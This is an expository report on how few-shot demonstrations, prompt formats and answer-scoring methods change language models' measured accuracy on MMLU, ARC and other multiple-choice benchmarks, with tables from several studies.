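# Few-Shot Demonstrations and Measured Accuracy on Multiple-Choice Benchmarks

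## Multiple-choice benchmarks, demonstrations and how answers are scored

A language model is a program trained on a large body of writing to predict what text comes next. Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Many of the most quoted benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, because a computer can mark them. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. Accuracy depends partly on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Testers often put one or more solved example questions in the prompt before the real question, and this often changes the score.

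Each solved example is a demonstration, or shot. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several. The terms spread with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) stress in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that demonstrations do not change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A demonstration affects the model's answer only as text in the prompt, so its effect ends with that prompt.

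MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the benchmark that appears most often in work on demonstrations. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, law and professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Every question has four options and one correct answer, so random guessing scores 25%, the chance level. The test set has at least 100 questions per subject. A separate development set has five per subject, and testers customarily place these five, with their answers, before each test question in that subject as demonstrations.

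This report also refers repeatedly to ARC and *MMLU-Pro*. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, split into an Easy part and a Challenge part. The Challenge part contains only questions that simple look-up and word-matching programs got wrong. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, labeled A to J, so chance accuracy is 10% on a question with all ten.

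### One question, two prompts

Hendrycks and colleagues open each prompt with a line naming the subject and end it with the word "Answer:". With an invented astronomy question, a zero-shot prompt in their style looks like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which of these planets has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Earth
C. Mercury
D. Mars
Answer:
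```

The one-shot version puts a second invented question, already solved, in front of it:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

What is the Sun mostly made of?
A. Iron
B. Oxygen
C. Helium
D. Hydrogen
Answer: D

Which of these planets has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Earth
C. Mercury
D. Mars
Answer:
```

In both cases the model continues the text after the last colon, and the right continuation is C. The six extra lines reveal several things:

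- The layout: the answer comes straight after "Answer:", on the same line, with no explanation before it.
- The labels: the answer is a letter. In the zero-shot prompt, "Mercury" would be just as sensible a reply as "C".
- The length: one character, and then the next question begins.
- The subject and its level. "Astronomy" already stood in the first line, but the example shows that it means school astronomy.
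- One correct answer, namely that the Sun is mostly hydrogen.

Only the last item is a fact about the world, and it doesn't help answer a question about planetary years. The example also happens to have the answer D, which a model may simply copy. How much of the rest is new to the model depends on the template. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the software behind the company's public ranking of open models at first left out the subject line, so in that version a demonstration gave the model a clue to the subject that the template did not. Brown and colleagues compare the one-shot setting to briefing human workers, who also tend to get one example, since an instruction alone can leave the expected form of the answer unclear.

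### Lettered and cloze formats

Both prompts above use the lettered format, in which the options appear with labels and the model answers with a label. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question followed by "Answer:", without the options. The testing program appends each option's text in turn (" Venus", " Earth", " Mercury", " Mars") and computes the probability the model assigns to it. The most probable option counts as the answer.

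The cloze format exists because of base models, which are trained only to predict the next piece of text, unlike instruction-tuned models such as chat assistants, which are trained further to follow requests. Finishing a sentence is closer to a base model's training than picking a letter from a list. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) trace the cloze format to the GPT-3 work and defend it for models that have some of the knowledge but have not yet learned to answer by letter. Their standard calls for running both formats and keeping the better score.

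The cloze format doesn't work for options such as "none of the above", which mean nothing unless the model can see the other options. It fits best where the task is already to continue a text. The usual example is HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible ending to a short scene. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a man who puts bread in a toaster, where the correct option finishes the sentence. A four-option question takes one run of the model in the lettered format and at least four in the cloze format. A widely used evaluation program from EleutherAI, a non-profit lab, supports both formats, and the *task configuration* page of its manual lists them as "cloze" and "mcq", which a tester can select by name.

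### Probability scoring and text parsing

A model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Probability scoring uses these numbers directly and never lets the model write anything. In the lettered format the program looks up the probabilities of the four letters and takes the largest:

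predicted answer = the letter *t* in {A, B, C, D} with the highest *P*(*t* | prompt)

Scoring that compares only the option letters always produces an answer, even if the model was about to write something else. Hugging Face gives a half-serious example in which the most probable token overall is "Zygote", but the model is still marked correct because the right letter ranks first among the four. A model's probability mass on the answer choices is the total probability it gives to the listed options. In the Zygote example, most of the probability may lie outside them.

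In text parsing, the model writes freely and a program extracts its answer from the text. The readable-answer rate is the share of outputs from which the program can extract an answer. Testers often have to use text parsing. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, used generated letters for their Stanford leaderboard because many commercial interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, returned no token probabilities. Text parsing also suits chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. *MMLU-Pro* uses five chain-of-thought demonstrations per discipline.

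### Knowing the answer and losing the point

A model that would answer "Mercury" if asked the astronomy question in conversation can still be marked wrong, for a different reason under each scoring method.

When options are labeled with letters and scored by probability, the model has to find the right option, connect it with its letter, and put its probability on the exact token that the scoring program looks up. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the second step symbol binding. They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it favored A. When they swapped pizza and French beans, it still favored A, which now stood for French beans. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) isolates symbol binding with questions like "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", which state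 the needed fact, so a wrong letter is unlikely to come from a gap in knowledge.

The last step, choosing which token to score, can change the result. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space before it is token 423. After "Answer:" the next token is normally the letter with its space. A tester who types the space into the prompt and looks up the bare letter gets a different probability, and sometimes a different top answer. Instruction-tuned models may also open with "Sure" or a refusal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) warn in *My Answer is C* that the most probable letter at the first token can then differ from the letter the model goes on to write.

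The cloze format scores the text of each option instead of its letter, so the wording of the options affects the result. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model that understands the question puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not an option. This leaves less probability for the correct answer, "Whirlpool bath", so a more common word like "Puddle" can score higher.

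Length does similar damage. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token option at 0.4 per token comes to 0.064 and loses to a one-token option at 0.1, although each of its tokens was far more expected. Testers correct for this in several ways:

- divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens;
- divide it by the number of characters instead;
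- divide the option's probability after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:", which also offsets the handicap of rare wording.

The corrections can produce different answers to the same question, as Robinson and colleagues show with an example, so a model may be scored right under one and wrong under another.

Text parsing fails in simpler ways. A program searches the model's reply for a pattern and compares the match with the answer key, but a reply of "Mercury" contains no label to find. Demonstrations do not always prevent this. Claude 3 answered Mai and Liang's five-shot prompts in complete sentences until they added an instruction to give only a single letter. Small formatting differences can also cause a miss. The *MMLU-Pro* program looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, and *ABCD* (2026), which uses patterns modeled on it, attributes most of the misses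 it inspected to formatting faults such as missing spaces. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, separate these failures from failures at the comparison stage. "Final answer: Mercury" follows the pattern they ask for, but an exact comparison with "C" rejects it.

Scores also depend on what the program does when its search for an answer fails. As a fallback, the *MMLU-Pro* program accepts the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the reply, so "I think it is Mercury" would count as a vote for option I because of the pronoun. If nothing matches, the program picks an option at random. Newer pipelines use a second model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs five patterns over each reply, then has a small language model read the reply and name the letter. It uses the patterns' result only if the small model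 gives no letter.

### The shot curve

*A*(*k*) is a model's accuracy with *k* demonstrations. The shot curve plots *A*(*k*) against *k* with everything else fixed: the model, the questions, the wording, the format and the scoring method. The gain from adding one more demonstration to *k* demonstrations is *A*(*k*+1) − *A*(*k*), in percentage points. The first-example gain is *A*(1) − *A*(0).

Suppose a model's accuracy is 50, 56, 57, 57, 58 and 58% as the number of demonstrations increases from zero to five. The first demonstration adds 6 of the 8 points gained. A tester who ran only the zero-shot and five-shot versions would see the 8-point gain but not how much each demonstration contributed.

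Varying only the number of demonstrations is hard because the examples themselves differ. MMLU has five fixed demonstrations per subject, so the measured gain from the first example comes from one particular question in each subject, and a different question might give a different gain. Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random for each test question, which averages over these differences but makes the result harder to reproduce exactly.

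### Knowledge or way of answering

The shot curve can rise even when the model doesn't choose better answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and makes no lucky guesses. With no demonstrations, the parsing program can read 80 of its replies. If the unreadable replies are spread evenly across the questions, the model scores 48. If one demonstration makes every reply readable, the score rises to 60. All 12 points are format gain, the part of an increase that comes from answering in the expected form rather than from choosing better answers.

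The size of that gain depends on the testing program as much as on the model. If the program guesses at random among the four options whenever it cannot read a reply, about 5 of the 20 unreadable replies are marked correct. The zero-shot score is then 53, and the same demonstration appears to add 7 points. Probability scoring produces no unreadable replies, so a model with sound symbol binding might score 60 without any demonstrations, in which case the first one would add nothing.

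Demonstrations could also help a model choose better answers without changing its weights. The model may have knowledge that it fails to apply without examples, and an example from the right subject, at the right level, may help it use that knowledge. Brown and colleagues deliberately kept their terms neutral on a related question, whether a model given demonstrations learns a task on the spot or recognizes one it met in training. When a score rises after an added example, the model may be able to use more of its knowledge, or only its way of answering may have changed. The shot curve alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because either change would raise it.

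## Experiments that vary the number of examples

A study can separate the first-example gain from the later gain only if it measured accuracy with no examples, with one, and with some larger number. Here, the later gain is accuracy with the largest number of examples tested minus accuracy with one.

### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues measured zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot accuracy in 2020 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (weights), and for seven smaller models of the same design, the smallest with 125 million. Besides ARC, their multiple-choice benchmarks included OpenBookQA (elementary science), RACE (reading comprehension from middle and high school English exams) and PIQA (common sense about the physical world). They scored all of these in the cloze format, so GPT-3 never had to answer with a letter. "Few-shot" meant 50 examples on ARC and PIQA and 100 on OpenBookQA.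 Where they had spare questions, they used them to try several numbers of examples and kept the best one for the test.

The scores of the largest model, in percent:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | First-example gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 68.8 | 71.2 | 70.1 | +2.4 | −1.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 | +1.2 | +6.6 |
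| RACE, high school | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| RACE, middle school | 58.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 80.5 | 82.3 | −0.5 | +1.8 |

Accuracy changes very little on most rows, and only OpenBookQA changes by more than a few points. Of its 7.8-point gain, 1.2 points come from the first example and 6.6 from the next 99, an average of 0.07 each. OpenBookQA is therefore a counterexample to the claim that most of the gain comes from the first example. It does not rule out the weaker claim that no other single example adds as much, because accuracy was not measured between 1 and 100 examples, and the second example may have added five points or nothing.

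The appendix of the GPT-3 paper reports these scores for all eight model sizes. Each cell in the next table gives the gain from the first example, followed by the gain from later examples, in percentage points.

| Parameters | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | −0.9 / 0.0 | −1.1 / 0.0 | +1.4 / 0.0 | −0.3 / 0.0 |
| 350 million | +1.7 / +2.8 | +0.7 / −1.8 | −3.4 / +3.8 | −0.9 / +0.1 |
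| 760 million | +1.6 / +3.5 | −0.2 / +0.7 | +1.0 / +1.8 | −1.1 / +0.2 |
| 1.3 billion | +2.1 / +3.2 | +0.9 / +0.3 | −0.4 / +4.2 | −0.7 / −0.1 |
| 2.7 billion | +2.1 / +1.8 | +0.4 / +1.1 | +0.4 / +2.2 | −1.3 / +1.1 |
| 6.7 billion | +2.4 / +3.2 | +0.1 / +2.2 | +2.6 / +2.2 | −1.7 / +1.5 |
| 13 billion | +3.0 / +2.3 | −0.6 / +1.7 | +0.2 / +5.0 | −0.7 / +2.1 |
| 175 billion | +2.4 / −1.1 | +1.8 / −1.7 | +1.2 / +6.6 | −0.5 / +1.8 |

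The smallest model has identical one-shot and few-shot scores on all four benchmarks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the zero difference between them is best ignored. Among the other models, the first example raises accuracy on ARC Easy and lowers it on PIQA at every size. The largest gain from the first example in the table is 3.0 points. On OpenBookQA, further examples add more than the first one does at every size except 6.7 billion parameters, where the two gains are close. The earliest evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that the first example produces a large gain, at least for cloze scoring.

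The same paper does report a large gain from the first example on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, several of which have short fixed answers such as yes and no. GPT-3 averaged 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32, so the first example accounted for 10.7 of the 15 points gained. More than half of those 10.7 points came from WiC, a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 0% on WiC without examples and about 49% with one, which added about 6 points to the average because the eight tasks are weighted equally. Random guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-3 was still no better than chance with one example. Ignorance can hardly explain a score far below chance on a yes-or-no question, so this part of the increase is almost certainly format gain.

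### MMLU in 2020, and cutting eight examples to one

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MMLU in the lettered format. The 175-billion-parameter model scored about 37.7% with no examples and 43.9% with five. The test set has 14,079 questions, so a gain of 6.2 points is far too large to be sampling error. These two scores don't show how accuracy changes between zero and five examples.

On MMLU, the three smaller models, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, stayed near the 25% chance level with and without examples. In Brown and colleagues' cloze tests, models of those sizes scored 58 to 64% on ARC Easy without examples. MMLU is much harder than ARC Easy, and the models also had to answer it with a letter. Either the difficulty or the answer format could have kept their scores near chance, and these results don't show which one did.

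*How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured only the effect of examples after the first. The study used code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained on program code, and sets of examples that other researchers had written for arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic reasoning problems. Replacing the usual seven or eight examples with one picked at random lowered accuracy by between 0 and 7%, whether the examples contained written-out reasoning or only answers. Most of these benchmarks ask for a number or a word, though CommonsenseQA has five options per question. The later examples therefore added little in these tests, but the study had no zero-shot condition, so it did not measure the gain from the first example.

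They attribute the small loss to redundancy among the examples. For each question they tried the examples one at a time and called an example positive if the model then answered correctly. On CommonsenseQA, about 58% of questions had at least six positive examples and only 8% had one or none, so nearly any example was enough for most questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy was about 83% with a single positive example, against 60% with the full set.

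That comparison should be discounted somewhat because the researchers identified the positive examples by checking which answers came out right. Random guessing on a five-option question would produce at least one right answer in seven tries 79% of the time. The same problem affects their finding that adding more positive examples to easy questions lowers accuracy. An easy question paired with one positive example is answered correctly by definition, so accuracy could not rise when more were added. This problem does not affect the 0 to 7% figure.

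In an unfinished note, Somani (2024) recommended scoring the strongest models of the time with no examples, or two at most, and using more only for smaller models, which still benefited from them.

### Five models sorting news

Dwivedi and Soni (2026) measured more detailed curves in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, giving five models 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples. The task was topic classification, not a knowledge exam. The models read news articles and labeled each one World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The prompt listed the four topics and asked for only the category name, and a program read the reply.

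Dwivedi and Soni measure performance by F1, averaged over the four topics. For Sports, precision is the share of articles labeled Sports that are about sports, and recall is the share of sports articles that the model labeled Sports. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Their sample has 58 sports articles, so a model that labels 60 articles Sports and is right about 50 of them has a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.85. When the topics are of similar size, the average F1 is usually close to plain accuracy.

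| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.1 8B shows the clearest effect of a first example in any of these studies. Its score rises 34 points with one example, doesn't improve with a second, and loses nearly all of that gain at eight. The first example also causes the largest change for Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B, but their scores fall, by 18 and 15 points. The two commercial models' scores change little. Their best scores are 3.6 and 5.2 points above their zero-shot scores, and neither difference is statistically significant on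 200 articles. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a 4-point difference would take at least 700 articles.

They attribute the 70-billion-parameter model's dip to two competing effects. A few examples lead it to reason about the examples, and more examples bring it back to short answers. Their design suggests a simpler explanation. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four topics is missing from the prompt, and a model may favour the topics it has just seen. That would fit the low at two examples and the partial recovery at five, though it doesn't explain why Gemini was unaffected. They used only one set of examples at each count, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

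The curve of Llama 3.3 70B also shows how much the measured score can depend on the program that reads the replies. Dwivedi and Soni's first program failed to find a topic in 19.5% of the model's replies when the prompt had no examples and in 76% when it had five. The measured F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.256, which would have suggested that examples badly hurt the model. A second program cut the failures to 2% or less and raised the F1 at five examples to 0.785. The first program's error at five examples was therefore larger than any real change in the model's performance.

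The published details of this repair don't quite fit together. The published explanation is that the first program missed topics buried at the end of long replies, such as a sentence closing with the word "World" in bold. But the printed code for that program searches for the topic name anywhere in the reply, ignoring capitals, and would have found it. Replies were also capped at 20 tokens, which would have cut the sample reply off before it reached the topic. The second program accepts the first topic name it finds, so a reply that mentions business before giving World as its answer would count as Business. The corrected scores are surely closer to the truth than the original ones, but it is less certain how much of the remaining dip is due to the model.

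### Abstract words and sentence pairs

*LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (Alhazmi and Jiang, 2026) uses a test much closer in form to MMLU. The model reads a passage and a sentence with a missing abstract word, then picks the word from five options numbered 0 to 4. With zero, one and two examples, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 64.8%, 70.3% and 73.6%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 65.8%, 71.5% and 72.3%. On the validation set of 837 questions, the first example raised the number of correct answers by 46 for Gemma and 47 for GPT-4o-mini. The second example added another 28 and 7, respectively.

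The first example raised accuracy by about 5.5 points in both models, more than the second did. The tests stopped at two examples, however, so the gain from later examples could still grow. Alhazmi and Jiang also ran the one- and two-shot tests only on the best open model and the best closed one. They did not run them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna 7B, which had scored 20.9% and 24.5% without examples, barely above the chance level of 20%. If those two models failed because of the answer format, they had the most to gain from an example.

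Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested up to 15 examples on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets. Two of the datasets have two labels, and MNLI has three: entailment (the sentence follows), contradiction and neutral. They scored the labels by probability, so no reply could be unreadable. They also averaged results over ten different sets of examples, which none of the studies above did.

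The best number of examples depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B did best with exactly one on all three datasets, while Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the top score came with at least one example. This is not strong evidence that demonstrations help, because each combination had eight conditions with examples and only one without. If the number of examples made no difference, the zero-shot score would be highest only about one time in nine. On MNLI and on SciTail, the science dataset, the accuracy of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B hardly changed with the number of examples, so their best number there means little.

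Microsoft's Phi-4-mini lost accuracy on MNLI when given one example, as its answers collapsed to a single label. It did not recover until it had more than five examples, and with 15 it reached 80.7%, level with Gemma 2. A test that stopped at five examples, as MMLU tests do, would have missed this recovery.

All three 2026 sweeps test reading and classification more than stored knowledge, and none includes any of that year's strongest models, so their curves may not apply to MMLU or ARC.

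### Which examples, and in what order

Once the tester has settled the wording, a zero-shot prompt has one version, but a one-shot prompt has as many versions as there are candidate examples, and five examples can be ordered in 120 ways. In their review of earlier work, Dwivedi and Soni report that Lu and colleagues (2022) found that order alone changed accuracy by up to 30% in some models. They also cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) as finding that differences between prompts can be large enough to reverse a study's conclusion. For this reason, Dwivedi and Soni kept the examples in a fixed order. This makes their curves repeatable, but a different order might have produced different curves.

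When a prompt contains a single example, the example's label can matter more than whether there is an example at all. Dikaios and colleagues compared how often each model chose each label with how often that label was correct. They measured the difference by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another label for the two distributions to match. For Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI, the distance was 0.141 with no examples, 0.007 with one entailment example, and 0.296 with one neutral example. A study that happened to use the neutral example could have reported that demonstrations hurt. Entailment examples worked best for most of the models, but Mistral 7B showed no significant preference.

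Choosing an example that resembles the question does not reliably help. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with one example, similar examples did significantly worse than random ones on the question sets SciQ and SQuAD. Few-shot scores in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) have spreads as wide as ±12.7 points, for Llama 2 13B Chat. The zero-shot scores have a spread of ±0.0, as expected with no examples to vary.

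Noise from the choice of examples appears at the first step of the accuracy curve. MMLU's five examples are fixed, so any luck in choosing them affects every model's score.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is also a sample of the questions somebody could have asked. The standard error of a single score, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy over all such questions, is

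√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. Brown and colleagues give 1.2% for a set of 1,500 questions on which models scored around a third, and the formula agrees.

The error of a gain is usually smaller than the errors of the two scores suggest, because the same questions appear in both tests and most answers don't change. Only the questions that switch matter. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and adding one example turns 80 wrong answers right and 50 right answers wrong. The gain is 30 questions, or 3.0 points. With *b* questions turning right and *c* turning wrong, its standard error is

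√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(130 − 0.9) / 1,000 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the example very probably helped, by an uncertain amount. If 230 answers had turned right and 200 wrong, the gain would still be 3.0 points, but the standard error would be 2.1 and the interval would include zero.

A table of accuracies doesn't include *b* and *c*, the numbers of answers that switched between right and wrong in each direction, but the net gain is enough to calculate how many answers would have had to switch for noise to be a reasonable explanation. On Alhazmi and Jiang's test, GPT-4o-mini gained a net 47 questions from the first example. That gain could be noise only if more than 570 of the 837 answers had switched, which seems unlikely. The net gain of 7 questions from the second example could be noise if as few as 13 had switched.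 OpenBookQA scores in the GPT-3 paper are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits a test of 500 questions, so GPT-3 gained six questions there from the first example. That gain could be noise if only ten answers had switched, while the later gain of 33 questions would require more than 280 switches.

This arithmetic treats the examples as fixed. Dwivedi and Soni computed their intervals by resampling the 200 articles, which accounts only for the choice of questions. Dikaios and colleagues computed theirs from the ten sets of examples, always on the same questions, which accounts only for the choice of examples. Both kinds of interval are too narrow for predicting results with new questions and new examples.

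### The place of a step and its cause

Carefully varying the number of examples can show that there is a step in accuracy, how large it is and between which two counts it falls, but not what caused it. One partial solution is to use examples that show only the format. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) used such examples for one synthetic task, and Mistral 7B's accuracy still rose from 80% with no examples to 91% with ten. Two smaller models stayed at 48% throughout, the score for always picking option A.

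Dwivedi and Soni attribute Llama 3.1 8B's 34-point jump to format. In their view, the model could already sort the news and needed one example to show it how to reply. This is plausible, but if format explains the whole jump, roughly half of the model's zero-shot replies must have been unreadable. They publish the rate of unreadable replies at every number of examples for the 70-billion-parameter model, but not for the 8B model.

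## Comparisons between models of different size and training

In Dwivedi and Soni's news-sorting test, one example raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 34 points and lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B by 15. The models differ ninefold in size and come from different releases, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and release. Other teams have tested many models, up to about fifty, on one benchmark, once with no examples and once with several. Most published only those two scores, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the first example.

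### Size

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *M3KE*, collected 20,477 four-option questions from Chinese exams, from primary school to university and beyond. They tested nine models with no examples and with five. Their method section describes prompts with every number of examples from zero to five, but the published tables contain only the two ends. The accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Training | No examples | Five examples | Change |
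|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-335M | base | 6.2 | 19.6 | +13.4 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | base | 16.1 | 24.7 | +8.6 |
| GLM-10B | base | 19.7 | 26.0 | +6.3 |
| GLM-130B | base | 32.8 | 27.5 | −5.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | instruction-tuned | 23.6 | 17.1 | −6.5 |
| MOSS-16B | instruction-tuned | 25.1 | 26.8 | +1.7 |
| BELLE-7B, 200,000 instructions | instruction-tuned | 26.6 | 29.9 | +3.3 |
| BELLE-7B, 2 million instructions | instruction-tuned | 33.3 | 29.8 | −3.5 |
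| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | 48.1 | 48.3 | +0.2 |

Liu and colleagues observe that the smaller base models improved more, with GLM-130B as the exception. The starting scores suggest that the gains depended on how often each model named a letter without examples. The prompt asked for a letter only, and the testers kept whatever letter they found in the reply. A model that always guesses a letter scores about 25%, but GLM-335M scored 6.2%, so it can't have named a letter very often. If a fraction *r* of the replies contained a letter and every letter was a guess, the score would be 25*r* percent. By that estimate, the five examples raised *r* from 0.25 to 0.78 for GLM-335M and from 0.64 to 0.99 for BLOOM. The estimate for GLM-10B rose from 0.79 to slightly more than 1, so it ended a little above chance. The smallest model gained the most because it started furthest below chance, and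 nearly all of the gain in these three models seems to come from naming a letter more often.

GLM-130B was the only base model that did better than chance without examples, and it lost 5.3 points when they were added, averaged equally over four subject groups. Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points in three of the groups and by 13 points, from 35.9% to 22.8%, in a mixed group of seven tasks that included religion, ancient Chinese and the civil service exam. Weighted by the number of questions, the loss is about 3.8 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that the examples interfered with the model's answers. Its developers had included instructions in its pretraining text, so it may already have understood the questions without examples. If so, the largest "base" model in the table also had the most training in following instructions, and the table can't separate the effect of size from the effect of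 that training.

Nie, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CFinBench*, offer a better test of size, because their roughly fifty models include several families in which one company trained the same kind of model at different sizes. The benchmark has 99,100 questions from Chinese finance exams, and the testers compared no examples with three. A program read the replies. The score gives 40% of the weight to questions with one right option, 40% to questions with several and 20% to true-or-false statements, so its chance level isn't 25%. The changes for base models, in points:

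| Family | Change with three examples, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B +0.4; 1.8B +2.1; 4B +1.8; 7B +2.0; 32B +2.5; 72B +1.6 |
| Qwen | 1.8B +2.8; 7B +5.4; 14B +3.1; 72B +0.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7B +2.8; 13B +3.3; 70B +0.1 |
| Llama 3 | 8B +11.4; 70B +5.3 |
| Baichuan2 | 7B +6.7; 13B +10.0 |
| Yi1.5 | 9B +1.2; 34B +2.8 |

Model size has no consistent effect on the gain from demonstrations. The largest model gains least in the first Qwen series and in both Llama series, but the larger model gains more in Baichuan2 and Yi1.5. In Qwen1.5 the gain stays near 2 points from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The change varies far more among base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from −2.5 points for Google's Gemma 7B to +11.4 for Llama 3 8B. The gain didn't decline steadily with size across Brown and colleagues' eight GPT-3 models either.

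Chance in the selection of questions can't explain differences this large. Nie and colleagues also scored eight of the models on a separate, smaller set of questions, and each model's gain there was within 1.1 points of its gain on the main test. But both sets used the same three examples per subject, so this check doesn't rule out chance in the selection of examples.

### Base models and their tuned versions

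Comparing a chat model with the base model it came from holds size and most of the training data fixed. Nie and colleagues made this comparison for eight models:

| Model | Base, no examples | Base, change with three | Chat, no examples | Chat, change with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi1.5 34B | 57.3 | +2.8 | 59.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 55.2 | +2.5 | 59.9 | −1.1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 47.2 | +0.2 | 48.2 | −2.7 |
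| Baichuan2 13B | 31.5 | +10.0 | 40.7 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6 | +11.4 | 42.0 | −0.3 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 46.1 | +1.2 | 30.8 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 24.5 | +3.6 | 34.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 35.6 | +2.1 | 37.5 | −1.7 |

The examples raised the accuracy of all eight base models, though InternLM2's only barely, and lowered it for seven of the eight chat models. In the Qwen1.5 models, tuning changed the effect of the examples more than size did. Tuning reduced the effect by 3.8 points at 1.8 billion parameters (from +2.1 to −1.7) and by 3.6 points at 32 billion. The effect differed by less than a point between the small and large models, whether they were tuned or not.

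The number of examples can also change whether a base model or its chat version scores higher. Without examples, the chat version beat its base model in seven of the eight pairs, but with three examples it did so in only four. For Llama 3 8B, the chat version's lead shrank from 15.4 points to 3.7.

*ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024) found the same split with probability scoring, where unreadable replies can't occur. The benchmark has 14,575 questions from school exams and other tests in Arabic-speaking countries, with two to five options each, and random guessing scores 29%. With examples in the prompt, the base versions of two Arabic-centered models, AceGPT and Jais, gained 2 to 10 points, while Jais-chat and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned on a large collection of tasks, lost accuracy. The examples didn't make up for the missing tuning, at least in the largest Jais. Its base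 version scored 44.8% without examples, so a 10-point gain would still have left it well short of the chat version's 62.3%.

Koto and colleagues add that the pattern matches results from two earlier benchmarks, CMMLU for Chinese and IndoMMLU for Indonesian. The result therefore holds in other languages and exams, but the agreement is weaker evidence than three unconnected teams would provide. Koto, Li and Baldwin worked on all three benchmarks, and all three scored open models by the probability of the option letters.

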